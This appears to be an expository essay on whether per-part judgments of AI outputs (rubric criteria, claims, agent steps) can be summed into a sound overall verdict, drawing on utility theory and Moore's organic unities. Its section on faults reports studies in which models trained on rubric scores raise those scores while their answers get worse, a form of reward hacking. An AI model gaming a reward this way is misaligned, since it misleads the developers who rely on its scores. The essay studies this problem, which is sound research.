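# When Local Judgments Fail to Add Up to a Verdict on the Whole Output

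## Judging an output by its parts

Decomposed feedback assesses an AI system's output by judging its parts. A judge decides whether each claim in an answer is true, whether each step of a proof follows, or whether an essay meets each requirement on a list, and a formula combines the results into one score. In a holistic judgment, a judge instead considers the whole output and gives a single opinion of it. The output may be a chat answer, a story, a proof, or everything that an agent (an AI system that acts through tools such as a web browser) did on a task. Developers use both kinds of assessment to compare and train AI systems, and they commonly treat the combined score as an opinion of the whole. This often works well enough, but an output with excellent parts can still be bad, which makes its score misleading.

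Many of the judges are now AI systems. An AI judge is a language model that receives an output and some context, such as a list of criteria or a reference answer, and returns a score, a preference or a critique. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output, C the context and ŷ the verdict. Such a judge has no access to evidence outside x and C. If an agent reports that it has repaired a file, the judge can't tell from the report alone whether the file works. The survey also covers newer judges that inspect files or rerun code before they decide.

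Much of the interest in these scores comes from their use in training. In reinforcement learning, each output a model produces receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often calculate the reward by checking the final answer or running tests. Elsewhere the reward has to come from a judge or from a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict people's preferences. Training pushes a model towards whatever gets a high reward, so a flaw in how scores are combined does more damage in training than when the scores are only used for ranking.

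### Why judge in parts

One reason is length. A trajectory, the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations on a task, often runs to between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), according to Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026). *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), on computer-use agents, describes trajectories of hundreds of steps and notes that the cost of human review has led many researchers to use AI judges. AI judges also have trouble with length. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges could pick the better of two trajectories for the same task. Accuracy was fairly steady below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. It fell most for judges that had to read both trajectories at once. Stronger models have appeared since, so the length at which accuracy drops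 sharply has probably changed.

A short output can also be hard to judge if its merits and faults are of different kinds. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had the same workers choose the better of two answers and mark the individual errors in an answer. Each task took about six minutes per question, but the workers agreed with one another more about the errors, which Wu and colleagues attributed to that task's more concrete definitions. In *Prosa* (2026), Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues found a similar pattern when three AI judges ranked 16 models on real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When the judges gave each answer one overall mark, the two that differed most gave only 7 of the 16 models the same rank. When they used lists of yes-or-no criteria, with the uninformative ones filtered out, all three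 produced the same ranking. This agreement doesn't show that the ranking was accurate, because a shared checklist can lead all three judges to the same mistake.

A single reward at the end of a long trajectory does not show which action led to the result. In Zhang's example, one wrong tool call at the third turn receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions that follow it. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) describes such feedback as coarse and sparse, and instead supplies human labels for the individual steps.

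### Three ways of cutting an output up

A judge can evaluate an output one criterion at a time. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional knowledge work, has 15 criteria for each task, five of them mandatory. For each criterion, an AI judge receives only that criterion and the model's output, and returns pass or fail. A list of weighted criteria is called a rubric.

Another way is to cut the text itself into segments or claims. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the question is which three gases are most common in the earth's atmosphere, and the answer names nitrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide. The third should be argon. An annotator marks the sentence about carbon dioxide as false and leaves the other two unmarked.

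An agent's work divides naturally into steps in time. In *Counsel* (2026), an AI judge examines each action in a trajectory, writes a short critique, and records whether the step contains an error. The judge sees the information the agent had at that moment, but not the later steps or the verdicts on earlier ones. A monitor watching the agent work would be in the same position.

These ways of dividing an output can be combined. Wu and colleagues looked for irrelevance in parts of sentences, falsehood in whole sentences, and missing information in the answer as a whole. A judge can also read the whole output while judging one part. Wu and colleagues' model for scoring sentences received the complete answer, and *OSWorld-Pro* puts an entire trajectory into one request and collects labels for every step. A criterion may also concern how the parts connect. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications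 for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes instructions for writing rubrics that give priority to such criteria (for example, whether later content builds on what came before) over checks that an answer mentions some item. A local judgment is therefore a judgment of one part of an output (a claim, a step or one criterion), made without deciding on the whole, no matter how much of the output the judge reads.

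### Scores, rules and verdicts

Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *AsymmetryZero*, a framework for turning experts' requirements into tests, keep the elements of such an assessment neatly apart. For many of the criteria a panel of AI judges votes, and a strict majority settles the local score, v = 1 for a pass and v = 0 for a fail. Each criterion has a weight w, and the task score is

S = w1·v1 + w2·v2 + ... + wn·vn.

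The output passes if the sum S reaches a threshold τ. The votes yield local judgments, the sum and its threshold form the aggregation rule, and the pass or fail is the verdict on the whole output.

Suppose three criteria have weights of 50, 30 and 20, and the threshold is 70. An output must meet the first criterion to pass, because the other two add up to only 50. It must also meet at least one of the other two, and either is enough. Whoever chose the weights set these rules, perhaps without noticing, and they may or may not suit the task.

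Other rules for combining judgments are in use. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes scoring each segment of a text and adding up the scores. *DeliverBench* (2026), a test built on multi-stage professional projects, adds positive and negative weights and separately checks a set of unweighted fatal conditions. For chains of reasoning, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) starts from the principle that a chain is correct if and only if every step is correct, so the lowest step score decides the result, whatever the total.

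To put the question generally, write s1, ..., sn for the local scores, and V(whole) for the verdict that a sound judge of the whole output would give, one with all the necessary evidence. Is there any aggregation rule f such that

V(whole) = f(s1, ..., sn)

for every output? And if there is, can f be a sum? A yes to the first does not bring a yes to the second, and a sum is correct only under rather special conditions.

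Adding up local scores can, however, rank outputs exactly as a rating of the whole does. Wu and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 by rewarding each new sentence according to how much it changed a program's toxicity rating of the text so far. When these changes are added up, the intermediate ratings cancel, leaving only the difference between the ratings of the empty text and the finished one. The sum works because each local score is the difference between two ratings of the whole text so far, and so already takes context into account. GPT-2 ended with a toxicity of 0.081 when trained this way, compared with 0.130 when it received a single reward at the end. Since both methods rank texts alike, the improvement presumably came from showing the model which sentences made the text more toxic.

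Philosophers of language ask a related question about sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the principle of compositionality holds that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on its structure and the meanings of its constituents. Swapping the names in "Caesar conquered Gaul" changes the meaning but not the words, which is consistent with the principle because it includes structure as an input. The formula f(s1, ..., sn) has no separate input for structure, so it cannot account for structure unless one of the scores records it.

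### Three faults

A combined score can differ from a sound judge's verdict because a local judgment is mistaken. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on rubric scores from one AI judge and had three stronger judges recheck the same criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% later. The most common mistake was crediting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. A better judge would address this without a change to the aggregation rule. Local mistakes also do not always change the overall verdict. When Looram and colleagues replaced panels of large models with panels of small ones, about one in six criterion decisions changed, but the scores for whole tasks often stayed comparatively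 stable.

The local judgments may instead all be right and the rule for combining them wrong. A proof with nine sound steps, each scored 1, and one false step, scored 0, is invalid, but its average score of 0.9 makes it look good. A rule that takes the minimum score would return 0. This is the *wrong rule* fault, in which the local scores determine the right verdict but the aggregation rule does not produce it.

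*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an apparent case of this problem in medical advice. Training a small model on a weighted sum of criteria raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which assess whether the answer gets the decision right for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The experimenters then grouped the training criteria so that a group counted only if all its criteria were met. This recovered about a third of the loss. The wording of the criteria cannot explain the difference, because it did not change. The all-or-nothing rule may not be the only cause, however, because the judge returned one verdict per group, and that verdict may reflect something about how the criteria fit together that separate verdicts would have missed.

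Two thirds of the loss remained, partly because no criterion forbade burying the crucial advice under unrequested material. Regrouping the scores cannot penalise a failing that none of them records. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal even with a strong training judge, and traced it to rubrics that left out important failings. This is the *lost information* fault, in which each local judgment is correct as far as it goes, but the scores omit something that any rule for combining them would need.

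To show that no function f of the local scores always gives the right verdict, it is enough to find two outputs that have identical local scores but deserve different verdicts. Any f must return the same result for both, so it will be wrong about at least one. This is true of sums, minimums and more complex functions.

Suppose that a hospital patient came out in a rash, that a nurse called the doctor, and that the nurse then gave the patient a new drug to treat it. An AI system might report this as follows:

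> The patient developed a rash. The nurse called the doctor. The nurse gave the patient a new drug.

Or it might write:

> The nurse gave the patient a new drug. The patient developed a rash. The nurse called the doctor.

Both reports contain the same three sentences, all of them true. A judge who checks each sentence against the hospital's records gives both reports the scores 1, 1, 1. But most readers of the second report will conclude that the drug caused the rash, and a doctor who relied on it might withdraw the treatment. The second report deserves a worse verdict, but any method of combining these identical scores will give both reports the same one. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) presents a collection of such rearranged accounts, which existing evaluators mostly failed to detect.

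In philosophical terms, the verdict on these reports does not supervene on the truth of their sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) sums up the idea as "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference", and gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, because the molecules fix that, but it need not sell for the same price. An aggregation rule that is always right exists if and only if outputs with the same local scores always deserve the same verdict.

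The word "cannot" in the slogan matters in practice. A developer who looks through a thousand outputs and finds no pair with equal scores and unequal merit has shown only that those outputs contain no such pair, and reinforcement learning goes on to produce outputs that were not among the thousand. A developer who does find such a pair can use it to identify the missing question. For the two hospital reports, that question would be whether the account gives the events in the order they happened. With that as a fourth criterion, the scores become 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 0, and a suitable rule can tell the reports apart. But somebody first has to realise that the order matters, and the judge then has to read the sentences together.

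## When adding up scores for the parts gives the right answer

Multi-attribute utility theory gives exact conditions under which a sum of separate ratings agrees with a person's preferences about the whole. Someone choosing a site for an airport, for example, might rate each site on cost, noise, safety and travel time, then add up the ratings. In *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965), an early work in this field, Peter Fishburn pointed out that most procedures for rating people and products assume some kind of independence between the criteria, often without stating it. He then worked out what that assumption means.

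The theory describes an outcome as a list (x1, ..., xn) of its levels on n attributes. For an airport, one attribute might be the cost in dollars. For an AI system's answer, it might be a local score such as accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. A value function v represents a judge's preferences if it gives a higher number to whichever outcome the judge prefers. Only the order of the numbers matters, so the logarithm of a positive value function represents the same preferences.

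A utility function u also represents preferences between lotteries, which yield different outcomes with known probabilities. The judge prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, explains what a utility means when the worst outcome is assigned 0 and the best is assigned 1. An outcome has a utility of 0.3 if the judge is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst.

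A language model can give a different answer to the same request each time, so choosing between two models means choosing between lotteries over answers. Reinforcement learning likewise raises the average reward across answers. A sum of part scores can therefore rank individual answers correctly and still give the worse model the higher average.

### Three kinds of independence

The weakest of the theory's main conditions concerns outcomes that are certain. A group of attributes X is *preferentially independent* of the remaining attributes Y if the judge ranks the levels of X in the same order wherever Y is held fixed. In the notation of Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2013), in *UCP-Networks*, this means that for all levels x1 and x2 of X, and y1 and y2 of Y,

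(x1, y1) ≽ (x2, y1) if and only if (x1, y2) ≽ (x2, y2),

where ≽ stands for "is at least as good as".

*On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016) gives an example in which the condition fails. A school that values science marks its students out of 100 in mathematics, physics and languages. Among students with 40 in mathematics, it prefers one with 90 in physics and 60 in languages to one with 60 in physics and 90 in languages, because it wants a student who is weak in one science to be strong in the other. Among students with 80 in mathematics, it has the opposite preference. The pair of physics and languages is therefore not preferentially independent of mathematics. Each subject on its own is still preferentially independent of the other two, because a higher mark is always better.

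*Utility independence* extends the requirement to lotteries. X is utility independent of Y if the judge's preferences between lotteries over X, with Y fixed, do not depend on where Y is fixed. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, give an equivalent formula: preferences have this property exactly when some utility function for them has the form

u(x, y) = f(y) + g(y)·h(x), with g(y) > 0.

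A change in Y can shift the scale for X or stretch it, but cannot bend it.

*Additive independence* is stronger still. It holds when the judge's preference between two lotteries depends only on the probabilities of each attribute's levels taken separately (the marginals), and not on which levels occur together. Bacchus and Grove illustrate the condition with a person who assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. One lottery gives each of the four combinations a 25% chance. Another gives a 50% chance of both and a 50% chance of neither. Both lotteries give a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, but their expected utilities are 2 and 2.5. Health and wealth are not additively independent here, because the person prefers the lottery in which they always occur together.

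Additive independence implies utility independence, which implies preferential independence. If u is a sum, fixing Y only adds a constant to the utility of X, which cannot change any preference between lotteries over X. A guaranteed outcome is a lottery without uncertainty, so whatever holds for all lotteries over X also holds for guaranteed levels of X (Keeney, 1976, *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*).

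Neither implication holds in reverse. Health and wealth in the example are utility independent of each other, because with wealth fixed at either level the person prefers the lottery with the better chance of health, and likewise for wealth with health fixed. For the other implication, Abbas describes a cancer patient who cares about quality of life and consumption. At any quality of life above the minimum, the patient ranks consumption levels the same way, preferring more to less. But the patient's attitude to gambles on consumption changes with health. In full health, the patient is indifferent between a gamble and its average amount for certain, while in poorer health the patient prefers the certain amount.

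### Ranking outputs that already exist

If the task is only to rank finished outputs, preferential independence goes a long way. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that an additive value function

v(x1, ..., xn) = v1(x1) + ... + vn(xn)

exists if every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest and at least three attributes are essential, meaning that they make some difference to the judge. The theorem also assumes that the judge's preferences are consistent, that levels vary continuously, and that preferences do not jump when levels change slightly. The functions vi are then almost unique. One can multiply them all by the same positive number and add a constant to each, but make no other change.

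Three attributes are required because preferential independence is too weak a condition with only two. Each "group" is then a single attribute, and the condition means little more than that a better level is better whatever the other attribute is. It does not limit how the judge trades one attribute against the other. With three attributes, the judge must also rank pairs of levels in the same order whatever the third attribute is, which restricts the trade-offs. For two attributes, *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn, 1970) uses a stronger condition that involves three comparisons at once.

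Ten attributes have 1,022 groups that leave out at least one attribute, but W. M. Gorman showed that it is unnecessary to check them all for preferential independence. If two overlapping groups are each preferentially independent of the attributes outside them, then so are their union, their intersection and the part of each that is not in the other. By Keeney's account of the result, checking a chain of overlapping groups is enough to cover the others. For ten attributes, the nine pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3}, ..., {9, 10} form such a chain.

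Debreu's theorem does not cover pass/fail criteria, because their levels do not vary continuously. For a finite set of outcomes, Fishburn gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a sum to represent the judge's preferences. The condition applies to any two equally long lists of outcomes in which each level of each attribute appears as often in one list as in the other. When the outcomes are paired across the lists, the judge cannot like every outcome on one list at least as much as its partner on the other and like some outcome strictly more. This is necessary because a sum gives both lists the same total.

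The school in Grabisch and Labreuche's example violates this condition. It prefers a student with marks of (40, 90, 60) to one with (40, 60, 90), and a student with (80, 60, 90) to one with (80, 90, 60). In each subject, the two preferred students have the same pair of marks as the other two, so the combined totals are equal however many points each mark is worth. No sum of points for the separate marks can represent the school's preferences, because it would have to give the preferred students a higher combined total.

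Fishburn recommends deliberately looking for violations of this kind. If none is found, he takes that as some support for adding up the scores. He also warns that "additive utilities might not exist in some situations where their use seems attractive".

### The lottery test

For lotteries, Fishburn's theorem is simpler. The utility function is a sum, u = u1(x1) + ... + un(xn), if and only if the attributes are additively independent. With two attributes, X and Y, a judge can test this by comparing two lotteries, each with two equally likely results. If x and x′ are two levels of X, and y and y′ are two levels of Y, the *matched* lottery gives (x, y) or (x′, y′), and the *mixed* lottery gives (x, y′) or (x′, y). When x and y are the best levels and x′ and y′ the worst, the matched lottery gives both best levels or both worst, while the mixed lottery always gives one of each.

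Every level has the same probability in both lotteries, so a judge with additively independent preferences must be indifferent between them. The converse also holds. Suppose the judge is indifferent for every choice of levels. The expected utilities are then equal:

½u(x, y) + ½u(x′, y′) = ½u(x, y′) + ½u(x′, y).

Now hold x′ and y′ fixed at some reference levels x0 and y0, multiply by two and rearrange:

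u(x, y) = u(x, y0) + [u(x0, y) − u(x0, y0)].

The first term depends only on x and the bracket only on y, so we can name them u1(x) and u2(y). Then u(x, y) = u1(x) + u2(y), as required.

The test can use a single reference outcome because the proof does. In one of Fishburn's exercises, the attributes are a bridge's cost and construction time. The tester can keep one outcome, $100 million and four years, in every matched lottery and vary only the outcome paired with it.

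Suppose now that a judge rates answers by their accuracy a and clarity c, each between 0 and 1, and has the utility function

u = 0.3a + 0.2c + 0.5ac.

An accurate and clear answer has a utility of 1, and an answer that is neither has a utility of 0, so the matched lottery is worth 0.5. An accurate but unclear answer has a utility of 0.3, and a clear but inaccurate one has a utility of 0.2, so the mixed lottery is worth 0.25. Because the judge prefers the matched lottery rather than being indifferent between the two, no sum of a function of accuracy and a function of clarity can represent these preferences between lotteries.

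Two models can each give accurate answers half the time and clear answers half the time, yet differ in how often their answers are both. In this example, the first model's accurate answers are also its clear ones, while the second model's answers are never both accurate and clear. A developer who looks only at the average score for each criterion sees no difference between the models, but this judge rates one twice as good as the other.

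Adjusting the weights does not help. Each unit of accuracy is worth 0.3 to this judge when clarity is 0, and 0.8 when clarity is 1. A developer might use the average values as weights, 0.55 for accuracy and 0.45 for clarity. The weighted sum then gives 0.55 to an answer with accuracy 1 and clarity 0, and 0.5 to an answer that scores 0.5 on both. The judge prefers the second answer, with a utility of 0.375 compared with 0.3 for the first.

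For ranking individual answers, though, a different sum works perfectly. The judge's utility function is the same as

u = 0.5(a + 0.4)(c + 0.6) − 0.12,

so log(a + 0.4) + log(c + 0.6) is higher for whichever answer the judge prefers. Fishburn warns of this gap: even where some sum represents a judge's ranking, other functions that represent the same ranking need not be sums. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) derives the general form of a utility function for a judge whose ranking of certain outcomes is additive. It combines separate assessments of the attributes by means of one further function, which describes more than a plain sum can.

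The test has to succeed at all levels, not only at the extremes. Consider the utility function u = 0.5a + 0.5c + a(1 − a)c(1 − c). The last term is zero whenever accuracy (a) and clarity (c) are each 0 or 1, so a judge who compares only the best and worst levels finds the two lotteries equally good. But with levels of 0.5 and 0, the matched lottery is worth about 0.28 and the mixed one 0.25. Two pass-or-fail criteria have no levels in between, so one comparison is enough.

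### Parts that raise or lower each other's value

Accuracy and clarity in the example are utility independent of each other, because u is a straight line in a for any fixed c, and in c for any fixed a. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, showed that such preferences allow only one kind of interaction. Let the utility of the worst outcome (x0, y0) be 0. By the formula for utility independence, there are functions f and g such that

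u(x, y) = f(y)·u(x, y0) + u(x0, y) and u(x, y) = g(x)·u(x0, y) + u(x, y0).

Setting the right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

[f(y) − 1] / u(x0, y) = [g(x) − 1] / u(x, y0).

The left side does not change with x and the right side does not change with y, so both must equal some constant k. Substituting back, we obtain

u(x, y) = u(x, y0) + u(x0, y) + k·u(x, y0)·u(x0, y).

To find k, the judge needs to value one outcome (x1, y1) that is better than the worst on both attributes, and each of its two good levels without the other:

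k = [u(x1, y1) − u(x1, y0) − u(x0, y1)] / [u(x1, y0)·u(x0, y1)].

The numerator is the value of the whole minus the value of each part on its own. When the parts are accuracy and clarity, k is (1 − 0.3 − 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2), or about 8.3. A positive k means that the parts are complements, so each is worth more when the other is present, and the judge prefers the matched lottery. If k is zero, the formula reduces to a sum.

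A negative k means that the parts are substitutes. Suppose a medical answer can include two warnings against the same danger, and either would probably be enough. Each warning alone has a utility of 0.8, and both together have a utility of 1, so k is about −0.94. The judge prefers the mixed lottery, which always provides one warning, to the matched lottery, because their expected utilities are 0.8 and 0.5. Adding the separate values would score an answer with both warnings at 1.6 instead of 1, so training a model on that sum would reward repetition too much.

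With more than two attributes, the formula becomes

1 + k·u(x1, ..., xn) = [1 + k·k1·u1(x1)] × ... × [1 + k·kn·un(xn)],

where u and each ui run from 0 to 1, and ki is the utility of an outcome with attribute i at its best and all others at their worst. By Abbas's account, this form or the plain sum holds when every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest. Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) reduces the checking to as many assumptions as there are attributes, each about trade-offs between two attributes or lotteries over one, and applies the result to a problem with six attributes concerning Mexico City's airport facilities.

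The formula is simple because it uses the same k for every interaction, but this means the attributes must all be complements or all be substitutes. It cannot represent an answer whose accuracy and clarity reinforce each other but whose two warnings duplicate each other.

The range of the scores also matters. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (Fishburn and Keeney, 1975) showed for this and two related forms that if utility has no upper or lower limit, either the utility function is a plain sum or some preferences reverse. In the accuracy example, a unit of accuracy is worth 0.3 + 0.5c, which is positive for any clarity c between 0 and 1. If the scale allowed penalties that took clarity below −0.6, the same formula would rank inaccurate answers above accurate ones.

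### How far preferences can depart from a sum

A weighted sum can fail even when the attributes don't interact. Abbas points out that a weighted sum of raw levels implies a constant rate of exchange between attributes. His contrasting example is wealth and air, where the money needed to make up for losing some air depends on how much air is left. That alone does not rule out a sum. The values of air and wealth can still be added if the value of air follows a curve that is steep when air is scarce and flat when it is plentiful, instead of a straight line. The same is true of an answer in which the fifth example helps less than the first.

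When the overall score is a product of positive scores, adding their logarithms still ranks outputs correctly, because log(s1·s2) = log s1 + log s2. But the sum of logarithms and the product can disagree when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the judge's utility is u = s1·s2, and compare an output certain to score 0.4 on both criteria with a gamble that has an even chance of scoring 1 on both or 0.1 on both. The certain output has a utility of 0.16, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.505. In logarithms, the certain output scores about −1.8 and the gamble averages about −2.3. Training on the sum of logarithms would therefore favour the certain but mediocre output, although the judge prefers the gamble.

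Taking logarithms also fails when a score is zero. Abbas discusses preferences in which the worst level of any one attribute makes the whole outcome worthless. For example, zero quality of life might make an outcome worthless however wealthy the patient is. If every attribute is like this, the utility function is a product in which each factor may depend on the levels of the attributes before it. It becomes a simple product of separate scores only if the attributes are also utility independent.

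Adding up scores can reproduce a strict priority between pass-or-fail criteria. Suppose safety always comes before accuracy, and accuracy always before style. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 produce exactly this order, because a pass on safety outweighs passes on both of the others. Fishburn proves that preferences with such an order of priority always have an additive representation when the set of outcomes is finite. He also notes that this can fail for infinite sets, for example when two scores can each be any rational number.

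A verdict that requires every part to pass can be computed by adding up the scores and applying a threshold. If ten criteria each score 0 or 1, the output passes only when the total reaches 10. Using the total without the threshold would be the same mistake as averaging the scores for the steps of a proof. Because of the threshold, the verdict itself is not a sum. With two criteria, for example, the matched lottery passes half the time and the mixed lottery never passes.

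The school's preferences are harder to fit. Curves cannot help, because the two sides of the comparison have the same marks in every subject. Taking a logarithm of the total or applying a threshold to it cannot help either, since neither can reverse the order of two totals. But a higher mark in any subject is still an improvement, so some rule that rises with each mark agrees with the school. Grabisch and Labreuche discuss such models, which they write as F(u1(x1), ..., un(xn)), where F rises with each input.

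Adding up scores for the parts can't rank the wholes correctly if a part is good in one context and bad in another. Many diners prefer red wine with meat and white wine with fish. Boutilier and colleagues give four utilities with the same pattern. Applied to the meal, they would be 9 for red wine with meat, 1 for red with fish, 2 for white with meat and 8 for white with fish. If we add points for the wine to points for the dish, red must get more points than white to rank the meat dinners correctly, but fewer to rank the fish dinners correctly. Weighting the points doesn't solve this, and neither does replacing the sum with another function that rises with the points for wine.

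In this case the scores may still contain everything the judge needs. If they record that the wine is red and the dish is fish, a rule that combines the two facts can return the right value, and the sum is a *wrong rule*. But two dinners with identical scores can deserve different verdicts if the scores record only that the wine is excellent and the fish is fresh. The judge can fix this *lost information* by finding out the colour of the wine. Some philosophers argue that the value of wholes in general can depend on how their parts combine.

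### Sums over overlapping groups

A sum can represent interactions between attributes if some of its terms cover several attributes at once. The attributes are put into groups, which may overlap, and each group gets one term. The utility function can be written as such a sum if and only if the judge is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities to the combinations of levels within each group. This condition is called *generalized additive independence*, or GAI. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) credits Fishburn with the theorem. When each group contains one attribute, the result is the plain sum. When a single group contains all the attributes, the condition places no restriction on the utility function.

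The school's preferences fit this model. Let the groups be mathematics with physics and mathematics with languages, so that

u = f(mathematics, physics) + g(mathematics, languages).

Suppose f gives physics a weight of 0.7 and g gives languages a weight of 0.3 when the mathematics mark is 40, and the two weights swap when it is 80. With 40 in mathematics, a student with 90 in physics and 60 in languages gets 63 + 18 = 81, and a student with those two marks reversed gets 42 + 27 = 69. With 80 in mathematics, the totals are 69 and 81. One judge could compute f and another g, as long as both saw the mathematics mark. For a given mathematics mark, the contributions of physics and languages add up, a property that Bacchus and Grove call conditional additive independence.

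When groups share attributes, it is hard to say what one group's score means. Suppose two students have the same physics mark, and the score for mathematics and physics is 10 for the one who is strong in mathematics and 5 for the one who is weak. Suppose we then subtract 5 from this score for students strong in mathematics, add 5 for those who are weak, and make the opposite changes to the score for mathematics and languages. Every total stays the same, but the score for mathematics and physics is now 5 for the strong student and 10 for the weak one. Braziunas and Boutilier, who give these figures, say that utility can "flow" between groups through the attributes they share. In a plain sum, the scores have no attributes in common, so only constants can move between them.

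A judge therefore cannot say how good the combination of mathematics and physics is until someone fixes a convention. Braziunas and Boutilier do this by choosing a reference outcome, such as a student with 60 in every subject. The score for mathematics and physics is then the utility of a student with those two marks and a 60 in languages. The score for mathematics and languages is the utility gained or lost when the languages mark moves away from 60, with physics held at 60. A judge can now give both scores.

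Grabisch and Labreuche are not satisfied by this convention. The terms depend on the order in which one takes the groups, and a term can behave quite unlike the whole. They give the example

U = x2 + x1·x3 + max(x1, x2),

which, for scores of zero or more, never falls when an attribute improves. If every reference level is zero, one of the terms that the convention produces is −min(x1, x2). It never rises when either attribute improves, and it falls when both do. A developer who read this term as the quality of the first two attributes, or who trained a model on it alone, would have things backwards. The total is correct all the same.

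### The number of interactions

If each single attribute is utility independent of the rest, but larger groups may not be, Keeney's one constant is no longer enough. The utility function then needs a separate constant for each attribute, each pair, each group of three and so on. With ten attributes, up to the group of all ten, that makes 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 constants. This is enough to represent any preferences over ten parts that each pass or fail, because there are 1,024 possible combinations and the one in which every part fails can be assigned a utility of zero.

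If interactions never involve more than two parts at a time, the single terms and pairs are sufficient. There are only 55 of these for ten parts, and for twenty parts there are 210, out of 1,048,575 possible terms. Grabisch and Labreuche prove that if a better level of any attribute never makes the whole worse in such a model, the terms can always be chosen so that they are never negative and never fall when an attribute improves. An analyst who fits the model to a judge's preferences can then check each term separately, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of attributes instead of exponentially.

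Judgments of the parts cannot supply these constants. To measure the interaction between two parts, someone has to compare outputs that have both parts, each part alone, and neither, with everything else the same. Even a plain sum needs some judgments of complete outputs, because a judge who has only compared levels of accuracy with one another, and levels of clarity with one another, has not indicated how much clarity a gain in accuracy is worth. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) states that setting the weights of n attributes takes judgments of n complete outcomes, or 2n if the reference outcome is not the worst one. The paper also cites evidence that people have trouble considering more than five or six attributes at a time, so they are least able to make the comparisons that would reveal a complicated interaction.

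However, the number of terms is not always a good guide to difficulty. When all ten parts must pass, the utility function has only one term, the product of all ten scores. Its single-score and pairwise terms are all zero, and none of the models with 55 terms can reproduce the function exactly. But adding the ten scores and applying a threshold of 10 always gives the correct verdict.

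## Organic unities and narrative coherence

The tests in the previous section show whether a sum fits a judge's existing preferences, but not whether a sensible judge of a painting, a life or a story would have preferences that a sum fits. G. E. Moore thought that such a judge often would not. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he warned against assuming that a whole is worth as much as its parts added together, and he called a whole that is worth more or less than that an *organic unity*. According to Heathwood's *Organic Unities* (2013), Moore opened a subject that earlier writers on ethics had mostly missed.

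Moore's own example is the experience of seeing something beautiful, which consists of the beautiful object and somebody's consciousness of it. In his view, an object that nobody sees has little value, and many people would say it has none. Consciousness occurs whenever anyone is aware of anything, and much of it has very little value too. Yet he held that consciousness of a beautiful object has great value, far more than the sum of the two parts' values. Moore also applied this idea to retributive punishment. He held that the crime and the criminal's suffering are both bad, but that the two together are less bad than the crime alone.

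*The Significance of Value Additivity* gives everyday cases. A football team of mediocre players who coordinate well may beat a team of brilliant individualists, and tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish.

In Moore's example the total is wrong, but a ranking based on it might still be right. Roderick Chisholm described a case in which the ranking fails as well. Two beautiful paintings are exactly alike, and looking at either is slightly better than listening to a certain piece of music. Yet one painting and the music make a better combination than the two paintings, because variety is good too. If each painting scores 10 and the music scores 9, the two paintings total 20, while one painting and the music total 19. Any other formula that scores a whole higher when one of its parts is better will also put the two paintings first, because the individual scores don't reflect that the paintings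 are alike.

### Whether parts keep their value

Thomas Hurka distinguishes two ways of understanding an organic unity. Suppose an unseen painting is worth 1, a moment of dull awareness is worth 1, and the experience of looking at the painting is worth 10. On the first reading, which was Moore's own, the painting and the awareness are still worth 1 each when they occur together, and the whole contributes another 8. On the second, which Christine Korsgaard has defended, the parts themselves become more valuable when they occur together. They might be worth 5 each, in which case the whole contributes nothing further. Hurka shows that the two readings can always give the same overall value.

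Moore kept the values of the parts fixed because he thought that two things cannot differ in value without differing in some other way, and the painting is the same whether or not anyone is looking at it. In *Are there organic unities?*, Dancy (2003) argues instead that even a thing's intrinsic value can vary with its context, and he appeals to an essential link between values and reasons.

*Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007) rejects as absurd the atomism that follows if parts have the same value everywhere and the value of a whole is always the sum of its parts' values. Moore avoids this atomism by denying that the value of a whole is always such a sum, while Dancy denies that parts have fixed values. The paper defends Moore's view, partly because letting values vary multiplies them needlessly. It also argues that fixed values preserve a link between values and reasons that Dancy himself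 accepts.

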